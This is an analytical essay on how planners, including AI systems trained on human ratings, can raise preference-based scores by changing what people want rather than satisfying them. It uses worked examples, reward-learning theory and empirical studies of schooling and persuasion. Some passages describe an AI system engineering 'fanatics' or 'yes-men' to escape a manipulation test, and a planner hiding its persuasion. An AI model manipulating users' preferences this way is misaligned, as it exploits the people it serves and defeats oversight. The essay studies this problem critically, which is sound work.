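# Changing what people want in order to satisfy them: preference manipulation and objectives built on aggregate preferences

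## Objectives built on what people say they want

Many institutions try to give people what they want. A government compares projects by what citizens would pay for them, a firm adjusts its product to customers' ratings, and developers train AI systems to give answers that human raters like. Pursuing such a goal requires gathering evidence about many people's preferences and combining it into one score or choice. A goal of this kind is an aggregate objective. The planner is whoever pursues it and has power over events, such as a government, a firm or an AI system. The problem is that the score depends on both the state of the world and what people want from it, and a planner can often change both.

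### Preferences, statements and welfare

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to somebody, unlike the claim that X is simply better than Y, and comparative because it ranks one thing against another, unlike the claim that X is good.

A held preference is what a person wants, whether or not they express it. A stated preference is what the person says or shows they want in a vote, survey, rating or choice. Economists mostly use "stated preference" for survey answers and "revealed preference" for wants inferred from behaviour. Here "stated preference" covers both, because an outsider can observe only what the person says or does. Welfare is how well things go for the person, which some theories equate with the satisfaction of their desires.

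In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a dinner guest named Erna can take the last apple in the fruit basket or nothing. She takes nothing, out of politeness. If the basket had also held an orange, she would have taken the apple. A host who inferred her preferences from her behaviour would conclude that she prefers nothing to an apple in the first case and the reverse in the second, even though her taste for apples is the same in both.

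Suppose Erna has an allergy she does not know about, like the narrator who longs for cherry pie in a case from Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014). She wants the last apple (her held preference), but out of politeness she says she wants nothing (her stated preference). The apple would make her ill, so her manners happen to protect her. One could object that Erna really does prefer, all things considered, to leave the last apple for somebody else. If so, her choice reflects both her taste in fruit and her manners, and a host learns little from it about which fruit to buy.

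### Three rules for adding people up

List's *Social Choice Theory* defines an aggregation rule as a function that assigns a collective decision to every possible combination of individual inputs. Three simple rules are enough for most purposes.

One way to build an objective is to assign each person *i* a number *U*ᵢ(x) for how well option x satisfies that person's preferences, add up the numbers, and choose the option with the largest total. Majority voting needs only people's rankings of the options, and x beats y if more people prefer x to y than y to x. Unanimity is stricter and places x above y only when everybody prefers x.

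The choice of rule matters a great deal. List's later version of the same survey, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, gives an example in which voters split 34, 33 and 33 per cent over three options. The table shows the example's rankings for 100 voters, with made-up satisfaction numbers added so that satisfaction can be summed.

| Voters | Ranking | Satisfaction from x | from y | from z |
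|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | x, then y, then z | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 33 | y, then z, then x | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 33 | z, then y, then x | 0 | 2 | 10 |

The same 100 voters, with the same wants, get a different result under each counting rule. If officials count only first choices, as in many elections, x wins with 34 votes. In head-to-head majority votes, y wins, beating x by 66 to 34 and z by 67 to 33. If officials add up the points, z wins with 627, against 430 for y and 340 for x. Requiring unanimity produces no winner, because there is no pair of options that all 100 voters rank the same way.

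The sum is the most informative of the three rules and the most demanding, because it requires comparing the strength of one person's wants with another's. Kenneth Arrow, the economist who founded the modern study of aggregation, thought such comparisons meaningless. The usual technical argument for the sum comes from another economist, John Harsanyi, and Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues set it out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). Suppose that every person and the planner obey the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, that people share the same beliefs, and that the planner prefers x to y whenever everybody does. Then the planner's objective must have the form

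*U*(x) = *w*₁*U*₁(x) + *w*₂*U*₂(x) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(x),

where the weights *w* do not depend on x. So under these assumptions a planner who starts from unanimity ends up with a sum. The theorem leaves the size of the weights open; Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal.

As List explains, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that works for every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively to the votes. The last condition means that if some voters switch to an option and nobody else moves, the decision cannot shift away from that option, and a tie becomes a win for it. Any sensible rule for following people's wishes will have something like this property, but it holds whatever made the voters switch. In the table, a planner who wants y to win the count of first choices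 needs to win over only one of the 34.

### Why preferences

Economists turned to preferences partly because states of mind are hard to measure. In 1920, A. C. Pigou believed that welfare consists of states of consciousness, but he also wanted something a science could measure. The nearest thing was money, which relates to states of mind only through what people desire and avoid. Vilfredo Pareto had already argued that social scientists should confine themselves to the order in which people rank things, since nobody could accurately measure quantities of pleasure. According to Heathwood, later economists dropped the states of mind and treated the satisfaction of preferences as welfare itself rather than just a sign of it.

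The other motive was respect for people's own judgment. Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy holds that the final test of what is good or bad for someone can only be that person's own wants. A planner who accepts it does not need a theory of the good life and has no right to impose one. Both motives persist. Fumagalli (2025) writes in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that welfare economists often rely on preference satisfaction and assume that they can infer preferences from choices. Fumagalli defends a version of this practice that counts only reasonably informed and consistent preferences.

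Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* defines preference utilitarianism as the view that an action is morally good if and only if it maximises overall preference satisfaction. A preference is satisfied when what the person prefers comes about, even if the person does not feel satisfied or know that it has happened.

Governments apply a cautious version of the same idea. The British Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, *The Green Book 2026*, tells officials to begin with market prices, which already reflect what buyers will pay. Where there is no usable price, they can infer preferences from behaviour, such as how much more a house costs near a park, or how much time and money visitors spend to reach a free beauty spot. They should ask people directly what they would pay only if good evidence of that sort is missing, because survey answers are often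 biased or inconsistent and may not reflect true preferences. The Treasury also allows officials to use surveys of how satisfied people are with their lives, from which analysts estimate statistically how unemployment or green space affects reported satisfaction.

AI developers turned to preferences because of a similar difficulty. They wanted systems that act on human values, but "human values" is too vague a phrase to program. Preferences gave them something definite to optimise, which a machine can estimate from comparisons and choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who criticise this approach, describe it as dominant in both theory and practice, and *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) still calls it the dominant technical paradigm.

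### Training an AI system on human ratings

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A system produces two answers to the same request, and a human rater says which is better, usually by some standard the developer has set, such as helpfulness, truthfulness or avoiding harm. Raters do this many times over. The developers then fit a reward function to the results, that is, a rule that gives a number to any answer. They assume that raters tend to pick the answer with the higher number but sometimes slip, so that the probability of choosing answer A over answer B is

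P(A) = exp(β*r*ᴀ) / (exp(β*r*ᴀ) + exp(β*r*ʙ)),

where *r* is an answer's reward and β measures how consistent raters are. At β = 0 they toss a coin; as β grows they pick the higher reward almost every time. With β = 1, equal rewards give each answer a 50 per cent chance, a gap of 1 gives the better answer about 73 per cent, and a gap of 3 about 95 per cent. Fitting means finding the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

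After that, training can continue without the raters. The system writes new answers, the reward function scores them, and training adjusts the system so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The system therefore learns to score well against a prediction of what raters would have said.

The method is also an aggregation rule, though developers rarely present it as one. They pool many raters' judgments as if one person had made them all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that this pooling amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank. If a first place earns three points, a second place two and a third place one, the 100 voters above would elect y, which gets 233 points to 199 for z and 168 for x.

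It is not entirely clear whose preferences these are. Raters mostly judge answers against a standard rather than say what they would want as users, and the wording of the question can change the result. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking people whether they would enjoy a system that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. The same people might well answer differently if asked whether such a system would be good overall, taking the law and the writers into account. Developers who trained on the first set of answers would have measured only enjoyment.

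### From a private wish to a score

In all these cases, the planner gets its information through the same steps. A person has a held preference and expresses some of it as a stated preference. Somebody records the statement as data, and a rule turns the data into a score. The planner sees the data and the score, but usually gets credit only for the score.

A town council that has promised to raise residents' satisfaction with the buses, as measured by a yearly survey, could get the same rise in the score in five ways. It could run more buses, which changes the world. It could change the preferences residents hold, with a campaign to convince them that a bus every half hour is plenty. It could change what they state by having drivers hand out the forms and wait while passengers fill them in, which makes complaining awkward and improves the answers but not the opinions. It could change what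 is recorded by surveying only people waiting at bus stops, which leaves out everyone who gave up and bought a car. Finally, it could change the rule for combining the answers, say by averaging over routes instead of passengers, so that a well-loved route with few riders counts as much as a crowded one.

Somebody has to choose the rule, and the choice can be open and well argued. *The Green Book 2026* lets officials give more weight to gains for poorer households. The weight is the national median income divided by the group's own, raised to the power 1.3, so £1,000 of extra income for a group on half the median counts as roughly £2,460. Officials who use the weights must show the unweighted figure next to the weighted one so that anybody can see the difference.

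People may misreport what they want even when no planner interferes. Erna does it out of politeness, and voters may do it to get a result they prefer. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when three or more options can win, every voting rule that accepts all rankings, always names a single winner and is not a dictatorship will sometimes reward a voter for submitting a false ranking.

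The planner can influence the first two links in three main ways: education, persuasion and social norms. Education often changes preferences by changing beliefs. For example, someone who already wants healthy teeth starts to prefer fluoride toothpaste after learning that fluoride prevents tooth decay (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Education can also change what a person fundamentally cares about. Persuasion aims at a conclusion the persuader has already chosen, and may rely on reasons, feelings or both. Social norms, the shared expectations about what people do and say, can quickly change what people say they want, as they do at Erna's dinner, but may leave their held preferences unchanged for years. Deliberately changing preferences in any of these ways is called preference shaping, whether or not the change is good.

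Economists used to answer such worries with George Stigler and Gary Becker's 1977 argument that stable preferences could explain even addiction, fashion and the effects of advertising, provided one allowed for changes in information, prices and income. Much of the profession then stopped discussing preference change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the argument does not cover every case, citing research on imitation, parental influence and habit, and the common experience of growing up and losing interest in childhood pleasures. But the assumption of stable preferences fits formulas such as Harsanyi's sum, which takes each *U*ᵢ as given and has no term for where it came from.

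Without that assumption, there are two ways to satisfy anybody. Zinke observes that if Ann is holding a banana but would rather have an apple, one can either get her an apple or get her to prefer the banana, and that a principle that counts only satisfied preferences is neutral between the two. In May 2007, a member of an online forum for utilitarians asked whether it would not be much easier to change people's preferences, if the point is to make those preferences and the universe match.

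## Why a planner gains by changing preferences

Whether changing preferences is easier than satisfying them depends on what each costs. Take a town of 100 households, of which 70 want a garden and 30 are content without one. The council has a budget of 210 and wants as many households as possible to have what they want. Providing a garden costs 8, and persuading a household that it is better off without one, for example with leaflets about pests and upkeep, costs 3.

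If the council builds gardens, it can afford 26, which leaves 56 households satisfied, including the 30 that never wanted one. If it instead persuades households not to want gardens, the budget is exactly enough to persuade all 70 that do, and all 100 end up satisfied. A survey taken afterwards would find nobody who wants a garden, and the answers would be sincere. But by the households' original preferences, building satisfies 56 of them and persuading satisfies only 30.

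The council does better by persuading people because its score depends on what they want after it acts, and it can change what they want. Changing a want also costs less per satisfied household than meeting it, and the score includes no penalty for changing wants.

A penalty has to be quite large to matter. Suppose the council must subtract *m* from its score for every household it persuades. Each 3 it spends on leaflets then gains it 1 − *m*, while each 8 it spends on gardens still gains 1. Leaflets remain the better buy as long as

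(1 − *m*) / 3 > 1 / 8,

which means as long as *m* is below 0.625. With a penalty of half a household for each one persuaded, the council still scores 65 by persuading and 56 by building.

Whether the council gains from leaflets also depends on its budget. With 560, it could build all 70 gardens and would have no use for leaflets unless it also wanted to save money. An objective creates an influence incentive when every best way of pursuing it changes people's preferences from what they would otherwise have been. The council therefore has an influence incentive with a budget of 210 but not with a budget of 560.

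In practice, some people are harder to persuade than others. If 35 of the 70 households cost 3 each to win over and the other 35 cost 20 each, the council does best by persuading the first group and spending the rest of its budget on 13 gardens. That satisfies 78 households, but only 43 when judged by their original wishes. So a planner with an influence incentive may still do a good deal to give people what they originally wanted, and an observer who sees the gardens being built could easily overlook the leaflets used to persuade the other households.

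Better knowledge of what people want does not remove the problem, since the council in the example knows exactly what everybody wants and still prints the leaflets. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, proposes building machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences and which start out unsure what those preferences are. This uncertainty gives a machine a reason to defer to people and let them switch it off. But his *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists as an open problem how to keep such machines from having an incentive to make human preferences easier to satisfy.

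Finding out what somebody wants can also be hard to separate from deciding it for them. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who chooses a career by asking one parent and accepting the answer. Banking will bring the child a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the parents agree, it doesn't matter which one the child asks. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can in effect pick banking by asking the mother. The paper calls such a learning process riggable, meaning that the learner's actions change, on average, which goal it ends up with.

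However, a planner can also gain by changing preferences without changing their average. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can switch to being rewarded when the other side wins. Either way there is an even chance that it will want white to win, so the process is not riggable. The program still gains by switching, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Similarly, a council could persuade households on rocky ground not to want gardens and households on good soil to want them. The number of households that want a garden would stay at 70, but the cost of satisfying them would fall.

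### Which wants a planner would create

The rule for aggregating preferences determines whose preferences are worth changing, and into what. If the council needs only a majority of satisfied households, it can persuade 21 of the 70, spend 63 and stop. If it needs every household, persuading the easier ones gains it nothing until it also persuades the most stubborn one. A planner who counts satisfied people gains from each one, and so has reason to steer people toward preferences that take few resources to satisfy.

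Such a planner also gains when people agree. Suppose the council has one plot of land, and 50 households want a playground there while the other 50 want a car park. Building either one satisfies 50 households. If the council first talks everybody into wanting the car park, building it satisfies all 100.

The result changes again if the score counts how strongly people want things. Suppose a household that wants a garden and gets one adds 10 points, while a household that is merely content without one adds 2. For 4 a head, the council can also make people who want gardens enthusiastic about bare paving instead, and they then get 10 points from the paving they already have.

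| How the council spends 210 | Satisfied afterwards | Points afterwards | Satisfied by original wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds 26 gardens | 56 | 320 | 56 |
| Persuades 70 households to be content | 100 | 200 | 30 |
| Turns 52 households into paving enthusiasts | 82 | 580 | 30 |

If the objective counts how strongly people hold their preferences, creating a passion for paving scores highest, even though it leaves 18 households wanting a garden and not getting one. Counting intensity still seems to improve the objective in one respect, because building the garden scores higher than mild persuasion.

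Stuart Armstrong had described this kind of outcome in an earlier forum post, *Optimisation in manipulating humans*. He considers an AI system whose task is to satisfy human preferences, and whose developers have written that task as a sum over every goal a person might have, counting each goal only if the person agrees to it. The system then does best by getting the person to agree to whichever goal it can achieve most fully. Armstrong calls the result an engineered fanatic.

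The fanatic the system creates depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Suppose the system can make somebody want a garden, a chess partner or an opera house, and could then deliver 6, 9 or 4 points respectively. It will make the person want a chess partner. If the developers triple the points for opera, it will make the person want an opera house instead. Tripling the opera points makes no difference to a system that cannot change people and serves somebody who wants a garden. Armstrong hoped to turn this into a test. Developers could vary the units for wants nobody has. If the person's final wants changed as a result, the system was probably manipulating them.

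He then found a flaw in the test. The system could turn the person into a yes-man, who agrees to anything it suggests, instead of a fanatic. A yes-man is useful under almost any choice of units, so the system would make the same change to the person each time, and the test would not detect it.

### A planner who needs only half the public

The council's score rises with every satisfied household. Many rulers instead want to get their own policy through and need the public only for its consent. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite of this kind. In each period the elite wants one of two policies, and its choice can change with circumstances. It can carry out a policy only with the support of at least half the public. Getting its way is worth *H*. Shifting the share of supporters by *x* costs *c*(*x*), which is convex, so each further point of support costs more than the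 last.

In the final period the elite has no future to plan for. If at least half the public already supports the policy it wants, it does nothing. Otherwise, it pays to raise support to exactly half, provided that this costs less than *H*. The largest shift worth paying for is Δ, which costs exactly *H*. So the elite cannot profitably overturn the majority if support for one of the policies is below ½ − Δ or above ½ + Δ.

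With *H* = 1 and a cost of 25*x*², Δ is 0.2 and the cutoffs are 30 and 70 per cent. An elite whose policy has 40 per cent support pays 0.25 to reach half and gains 0.75 net. At 20 per cent it would have to pay 2.25, which is more than *H*, so it doesn't try. If the cost falls to a quarter, 6.25*x*², Δ rises to 0.4 and the cutoffs move to 10 and 90 per cent. The elite with 20 per cent support now pays about 0.56 to reach half and gets its policy.

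The result for the period before is more surprising. Suppose again that the higher cost applies, and that 65 per cent of the public already supports what the elite wants this year. Next year the elite is equally likely to want this policy or the opposite one, and it cares about both years equally. It doesn't need to persuade anyone this year, yet it does best by spending about 0.06 to *reduce* support for its own policy to 60 per cent. This lowers its expected cost next year from about 0.28 to 0.125, because a majority for the opposite policy would be less expensive to win if the elite changed its mind.

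Kunievsky proves that a single elite never moves opinion away from an even split, however long it rules, and that it keeps opinion there once it is evenly split. Cheaper persuasion makes each step towards that split larger or leaves it unchanged. Kunievsky uses "polarisation" to mean only how evenly people divide between the two policies. A town split 50–50 over bus lanes is as polarised as it can be in this sense, even if its residents feel no hostility towards each other.

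Adding a second elite can reverse the direction. In this version, two elites that always want opposite policies take turns in power, and the one in power has to worry that its rival will later overturn the majority. It may therefore push support up to a cutoff where the rival would gain nothing on balance by overturning the majority. Kunievsky calls these positions "semi-lock" points. The table shows where support ends up after the first of two years, if the elite in power already has the majority it wants and the other assumptions stay the same.

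| | Cost 25*x*² | Cost 6.25*x*² |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoffs | 30% and 70% | 10% and 90% |
| One elite, support starts at 65% | 60% | 60% |
| One elite, support starts at 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Two elites, support starts at 65% | 70% | 90% |
| Two elites, support starts at 80% | 80% | 90% |

When persuasion becomes cheaper, a single elite in charge has more reason to break up a large majority, but two rival elites have more reason to build a larger one as a defence, at least over two years. If the cost falls below 4*x*², though, an elite can overturn even unanimous opinion for less than 1, so no majority is safe. In Kunievsky's long-run simulation of the rivalry, opinion returns to an even split when costs are low.

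Whether a planner gains from a united or a divided public depends on what it loses when people disagree with it. The council with one plot of land loses a point for each person who dislikes what it builds, so an even split is its worst case. The elite loses nothing when people dislike its policy, as long as half of them support it. Support beyond half doesn't help it today and becomes an obstacle if it later wants a different policy. When the public is evenly split, a small push in either direction produces a majority for whatever the elite wants, even if each person is quite stubborn.

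Many rulers have done the opposite. Alesina, Giuliano and Reich (2013), in *Nation-Building and Education*, study governments that used compulsory schooling to make their people more alike. When northern elites unified Italy in the 1860s, at most 10 per cent of the population spoke what would become Italian. In their model, citizens benefit less from a government that is further from them in language or outlook, and schooling reduces that loss. A democratic majority pays for some of this schooling because the typical voter benefits. A secure dictator does not, since he needs nobody's agreement. A dictator who expects democracy to replace him has the strongest incentive to provide it, because citizens he has taught to like his policies and borders may vote to keep both.

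In their data for 172 countries from 1925 to 2004, autocracies that faced revolutions were more likely to expand primary schooling sharply. This correlation fits the pattern, though unrest could have led to more schools for other reasons. The model helps explain why the threatened dictator differs from Kunievsky's single elite. He knows what he wants but may lose power, while the single elite is sure of staying in power but doesn't know what it will want. The dictator therefore has reason to fix opinion in place, as each of the two rival elites does.

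### Why the harm is hard to price

Economists have a standard way of handling externalities, the side effects that a price leaves out. If a factory's smoke bothers the neighbours, one can ask what they would pay to be rid of it and charge the factory accordingly. This works because the smoke does not change how much the neighbours like clean air.

Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, argues that influence on preferences needs separate treatment and calls it a manipulation externality. It occurs when one agent's action changes how another's preferences form, and so changes what the other would choose within their budget. The effect counts only if nobody anticipated, priced, compensated for or regulated it. Changes that come from a person's own learning or from public information do not count. The definition does not require dishonesty, so it covers some conduct that few people would call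 manipulation.

The harm from this influence is hard to measure because the influence changes how much compensation people would ask for. Before the leaflets arrive, a household that wants a garden would ask for a garden or the money for one. Afterwards, the same household would say that nobody owes it anything. A regulator who wanted to charge the council would first have to decide which answer to use.

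Perrier's main concern is the second welfare theorem in economics, which says that, under certain conditions, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing money and then letting people trade. Suppose a government gives a family enough to rent a flat near a good school. Before the family signs the lease, a car dealer's AI system talks them into wanting a new car more than the flat. They can afford the car, so they buy it, and the government's plan fails. Perrier proves that such a plan fails whenever somebody can intervene between the payment and the purchase to make people prefer something else they can afford. The proof is short and not very surprising, since prices and payments that suit one set of wants need not suit another. It leaves open whether the family is worse off. In a companion paper on the first welfare theorem, which says that competitive markets are efficient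 if people's preferences are taken as given, Perrier goes further and assumes, without proving it, that satisfying an induced preference is not worth the same to a person as satisfying one they formed themselves.

This matters for anybody who uses sales or ratings to judge whether people are doing well. Ruan (2026) points out in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that a system can become highly effective at satisfying wants it helped to create. Its sales and ratings would then look excellent for the same reason the council's survey does.

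### Backlash, rivals and scruples

The garden example assumes that people do not mind the leaflets. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) tested how 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain react to the prospect of persuasion. Each participant named a political issue they cared about and read a description of a campaign that disagreed with them on it. The campaign offered either to inform them or to change their mind, through either a human or an AI chatbot.

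People disliked the attempt to persuade. On seven-point scales, it made them rate the contact 0.50 points less acceptable in the United States and 0.57 in Britain, and it raised their sense of a threat to their freedom by 0.87 and 0.79. It also lowered their opinion of the organisation behind it by about 0.4 in both countries. Using a chatbot instead of a human lowered that opinion by a further 0.55 and 0.48. The researchers had expected people to react especially strongly to a persuasive chatbot, but they did not find this, and in Britain the combined penalty for persuading and using a chatbot was smaller than the sum of the separate penalties.

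So there is a penalty, but it is moderate and may not affect the planner's score. The chatbot made no measurable difference to people's willingness to take part in either country, which suggests that many would disapprove of it and talk to it anyway. The descriptions also told participants what the campaign was trying to do and who would be doing it. A planner can avoid much of the penalty by not disclosing either, and so has a reason to hide the persuasion.

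Attempts to change people can also push them the other way. Alesina and colleagues cite research by Fouka on American schools that restricted the use of German. The affected children of German immigrants were later less likely to volunteer in the Second World War, and more likely to marry within their own group and give their children distinctly German names. If the leaflets annoyed some of the 30 contented households into wanting a garden, the council would have spent money and lowered its score.

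Rivals raise the cost of persuasion in a simpler way, by reversing its effects. Suppose a plant nursery's advertising undoes the council's work every year. The council must now spend 3 a year to keep a household content without a garden, while providing a garden costs 8 once, so after three years the garden is cheaper. Persuasion is most worthwhile when nobody opposes it and the new preferences last. A more patient planner then has a stronger incentive to persuade, because it pays once for a change that helps it every year. Researchers have also proved a more general result about long planning horizons.

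AI could lower these costs for everyone, but perhaps not equally. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) raises the possibility that cheap, skilled persuasion will mostly strengthen powerful groups that already spend heavily on influencing the public. How much this spending achieves varies a great deal with the method. But the incentive depends on how the cost of persuading people compares with the cost of changing the world, so a planner can have reason to persuade even when persuasion works badly, if changing the world is expensive enough.

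The remaining check is the planner's own scruples. Council members might refuse to talk people out of wanting gardens, and many real officials would. But few institutions reject preference shaping altogether. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points to public health, where professionals treat the desire to smoke as a product of addiction and misinformation and consider it legitimate to change. Most people would agree about smoking, but a council short of money could make much the same argument about gardens, blaming the nursery's advertising for the 70 households that want one. If planners are willing to change distorted preferences, their scruples protect people only to the extent that they judge correctly which preferences are distorted, and they have a stake in that judgment.

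A firmer safeguard would be to stop scoring the planner on preferences it has influenced. *Optimisation in manipulating humans* mentions one version, in which the AI system has to satisfy the preferences people would have had without its interference. Under that rule, the council would build its 26 gardens, assuming the households would have kept wanting them. Armstrong concedes that it is unclear how to define such preferences. Before a leaflet campaign, one can at least ask people what they want. Their preferences are much harder to establish when a council has run the town's schools and planned its streets for a century, because nobody living there knows what they would have wanted without it.

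## Education and persuasion as ways to change preferences

In the garden example, every leaflet changed a household's mind, at a cost of 3 per household. Real planners can't count on a known cost or on success. Their results depend on which part of a preference they try to change, and researchers have measured such results in several school systems and in many recent experiments with AI.

### Facts, habits and values

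Most everyday preferences are derived, meaning that people want a thing for what they expect it to bring. Suppose a household expects a garden to bring 10 hours of enjoyment and 2 hours of upkeep a week. It counts an hour of enjoyment as 1 and an hour of upkeep as −2, so the garden is worth 10 − 4 = 6 and the household wants one. In general, an option x is worth

V(x) = *v*₁*q*₁(x) + *v*₂*q*₂(x) + …,

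where each *q* is how much of something the household expects from x, and each *v* is how much it cares about that thing.

New facts change the *q*s, which alters the derived preference but not the underlying one. If the council truthfully tells the household that a garden takes 6 hours of upkeep, the garden's worth falls to 10 − 12 = −2 and the household stops wanting one, though it still cares about enjoyment and upkeep as much as before. If a free mowing service then cut the work back to 2 hours, the household would want the garden again without being persuaded.

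Experience and habit can change the *v*s. After a summer on a friend's allotment, the household may find weeding half as unpleasant as before, which makes the garden worth 10 − 6 = 4 even with 6 hours of upkeep. A new basic value adds a term to the sum. If the household comes to care about wildlife for its own sake and values a garden's bees and hedgehogs at 5, the garden's worth rises from −2 to 3.

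It can be hard to tell which of these has happened. Perhaps the household would never have minded weeding and only found that out on the allotment, in which case it learned a fact about itself that summer. A survey on whether people want a garden would record the same answer either way. The difference matters later, because a preference that rests on a belief can change back when the belief does.

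In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI systems argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The systems could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it, but a later correction reversed the increase. The systems became much worse at promoting conspiracies when the researchers told them to use only accurate information. A planner who sticks to the truth can therefore change people's minds only in ways that the facts and their own values support, which may not be the changes the planner wants.

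Accurate information also fails to change people's preferences if they care too little about it. In *Parental Education and Expensive Consumption Habits*, the philosopher Danielle Zwarthoed (2017) describes research on British tourists who knew about climate change and flew on holiday anyway. She suggests that they valued foreign travel so much that they played down what they knew. More information about emissions would probably not have stopped them from flying.

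### What schools have changed

Breakthrough, an Indian human rights organisation, appealed to both facts and values in classes on gender equality that it ran in secondary schools in the state of Haryana. Students had 27 sessions of 45 minutes over two and a half years. The teachers told them that an equal chance of education is a human right, hoping that boys would start to care if their sisters could not go to college. They also explained that children do better when their mothers are educated, which gives even people who do not care about equality a reason to educate a daughter.

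Dhar, Jain and Jayachandran (2022), in *Reshaping Adolescents' Gender Attitudes*, tested the programme in a randomised trial of about 14,000 students in 314 schools, 150 of which received the classes. A few months after the classes ended, attitudes had become more favourable to equality by 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. This shift amounts to converting 16 per cent of the attitudes that had been against equality. Two years later, the effect was still 0.16 standard deviations.

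The students might just have learned what to say. To check, Dhar and colleagues asked them whether they had implausibly good traits, such as never being jealous. Students who claimed many of these traits generally expressed more support for equality, but the classes didn't affect their answers more than other students' answers. This makes it unlikely that students were just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. The evidence about students' behavior is weaker because most of it is self-reported. The researchers found only weak signs that the classes led more girls to apply for a scholarship or more students to sign a petition against dowries.

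The programme also shows that changing preferences need not make people easier to satisfy. Boys reported doing more housework afterwards, but girls did not report doing less. A girl who now thinks boys should do their share, but still does as much housework as before, has an unmet preference. A planner who counted satisfied preferences would treat her dissatisfaction as a loss, although Breakthrough would reasonably see it as progress.

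The Chinese government's aims were closer to the council's. It rewrote the high-school politics textbooks with the declared purpose of shaping students' views, and provinces adopted the new books in different years between 2004 and 2010. Students who started high school a year apart in the same province could therefore study from different books. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University. They compared the difference in attitudes between year groups in provinces that had changed books between those years with the difference between the same year groups in provinces that had not. This method removes the effects of lasting differences between provinces and of nationwide shifts in opinion.

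Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought bribery was less common and considered China more democratic. They were also more sceptical of free markets and unconstrained democracy. These shifts were mostly between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations. Trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general did not change, so the books seem to have raised trust in the government specifically.

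Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates. Of the people who would otherwise not hold the intended view, the persuasion rate is the share who come to hold it because of the message. The median across their questions was 8 per cent. At that rate, if 50 students in a year group would otherwise have distrusted officials, the message would win over 4 of them. More than a quarter of the questions had rates above 20 per cent. For comparison, earlier research put the effect of the American channel Fox News on its viewers at between 3 and 8 per cent.

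Some of the changes would make the public look more satisfied without altering what it wants. A student who wants honest officials and comes to think bribery is rare still has the same preference, but now believes it is met. If bribery is as common as ever, his preference is no better satisfied, in Zinke's sense, than before. A student who has become wary of unconstrained democracy, by contrast, has given up a want that the government did not intend to meet. The textbooks contained information as well as ideology. The word "election" appeared twice in the old politics text and 120 times in the new one, and students who had used the new one knew more about which offices people vote for.

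The reform failed to make students care more about the environment, which was one of the government's aims. Their attitudes moved slightly the other way, though by too little to rule out chance. The researchers suggest that students may have seen environmental protection as a threat to economic growth, which the government was also promoting. Political activity did not change measurably either, though students who had used the new books were less likely to invest in stocks and bonds.

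The division of Germany was a much larger intervention. East Germans lived under communism until 1990 and then came under the same government as West Germans. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, found that after reunification East Germans favoured state intervention more than West Germans did, especially older East Germans, who had lived under communism for longer. The gap remained after allowing for people's economic interests, and the working-paper version, *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (2005), estimated that it would take one or two generations to close. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023) found that 27 years after reunification East Germans still had stronger preferences for redistribution, the gap was closing more slowly than before, and people born after reunification seemed to have picked up some of their parents' views.

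It is unclear which route produced the gap. In *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln mention two possible explanations: schools may have successfully taught the virtues of communism, or people may have got used to a large public sector. Either way, the preference outlasted the state that created it. East Germans were then harder for their new government to satisfy, because they wanted more from it than West Germans did. A lasting change in what people want therefore helps a planner satisfy them only as long as the planner can supply what they now want.

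### Teaching people to want less

Unlike these three efforts, teaching frugality mainly aims to give people wants that take fewer resources to satisfy. Agenda 21, a sustainable development plan the United Nations adopted in 1992, asked governments and companies to promote "more positive attitudes towards sustainable consumption" through education and other means. *Creating frugal citizens* (Zwarthoed, 2015) defends teaching frugality in schools as a way to leave enough for the poor and for future generations.

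For Zwarthoed, a frugal person can live as well as others on fewer material resources and is stably disposed to consume little. Becoming frugal takes knowledge, values, skills and habits, so frugality lessons would use all three routes. Someone who learns to cook well with lentils still wants a good dinner but can get it for less money, whereas someone who used to love restaurants and no longer cares about food has lost a desire. Both changes leave more resources for others, and a planner who looked only at spending could not tell them apart.

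The price of a thing can be a poor guide to the resources needed to satisfy a preference for it. Zwarthoed gives the example of plastic toys, which cost little in a shop but use up petroleum that others may need. Some preferences also depend on what other people have. When the shipping magnate Stavros Niarchos ordered a yacht, he told the architect to make it 50 feet longer than the one belonging to his rival, Aristotle Onassis. If each man wants the longer yacht, they cannot both be satisfied, but both could be content with much smaller boats if they stopped comparing. Teaching people to care less about rank could therefore satisfy more of them with fewer resources, at least where they buy things for the sake of rank.

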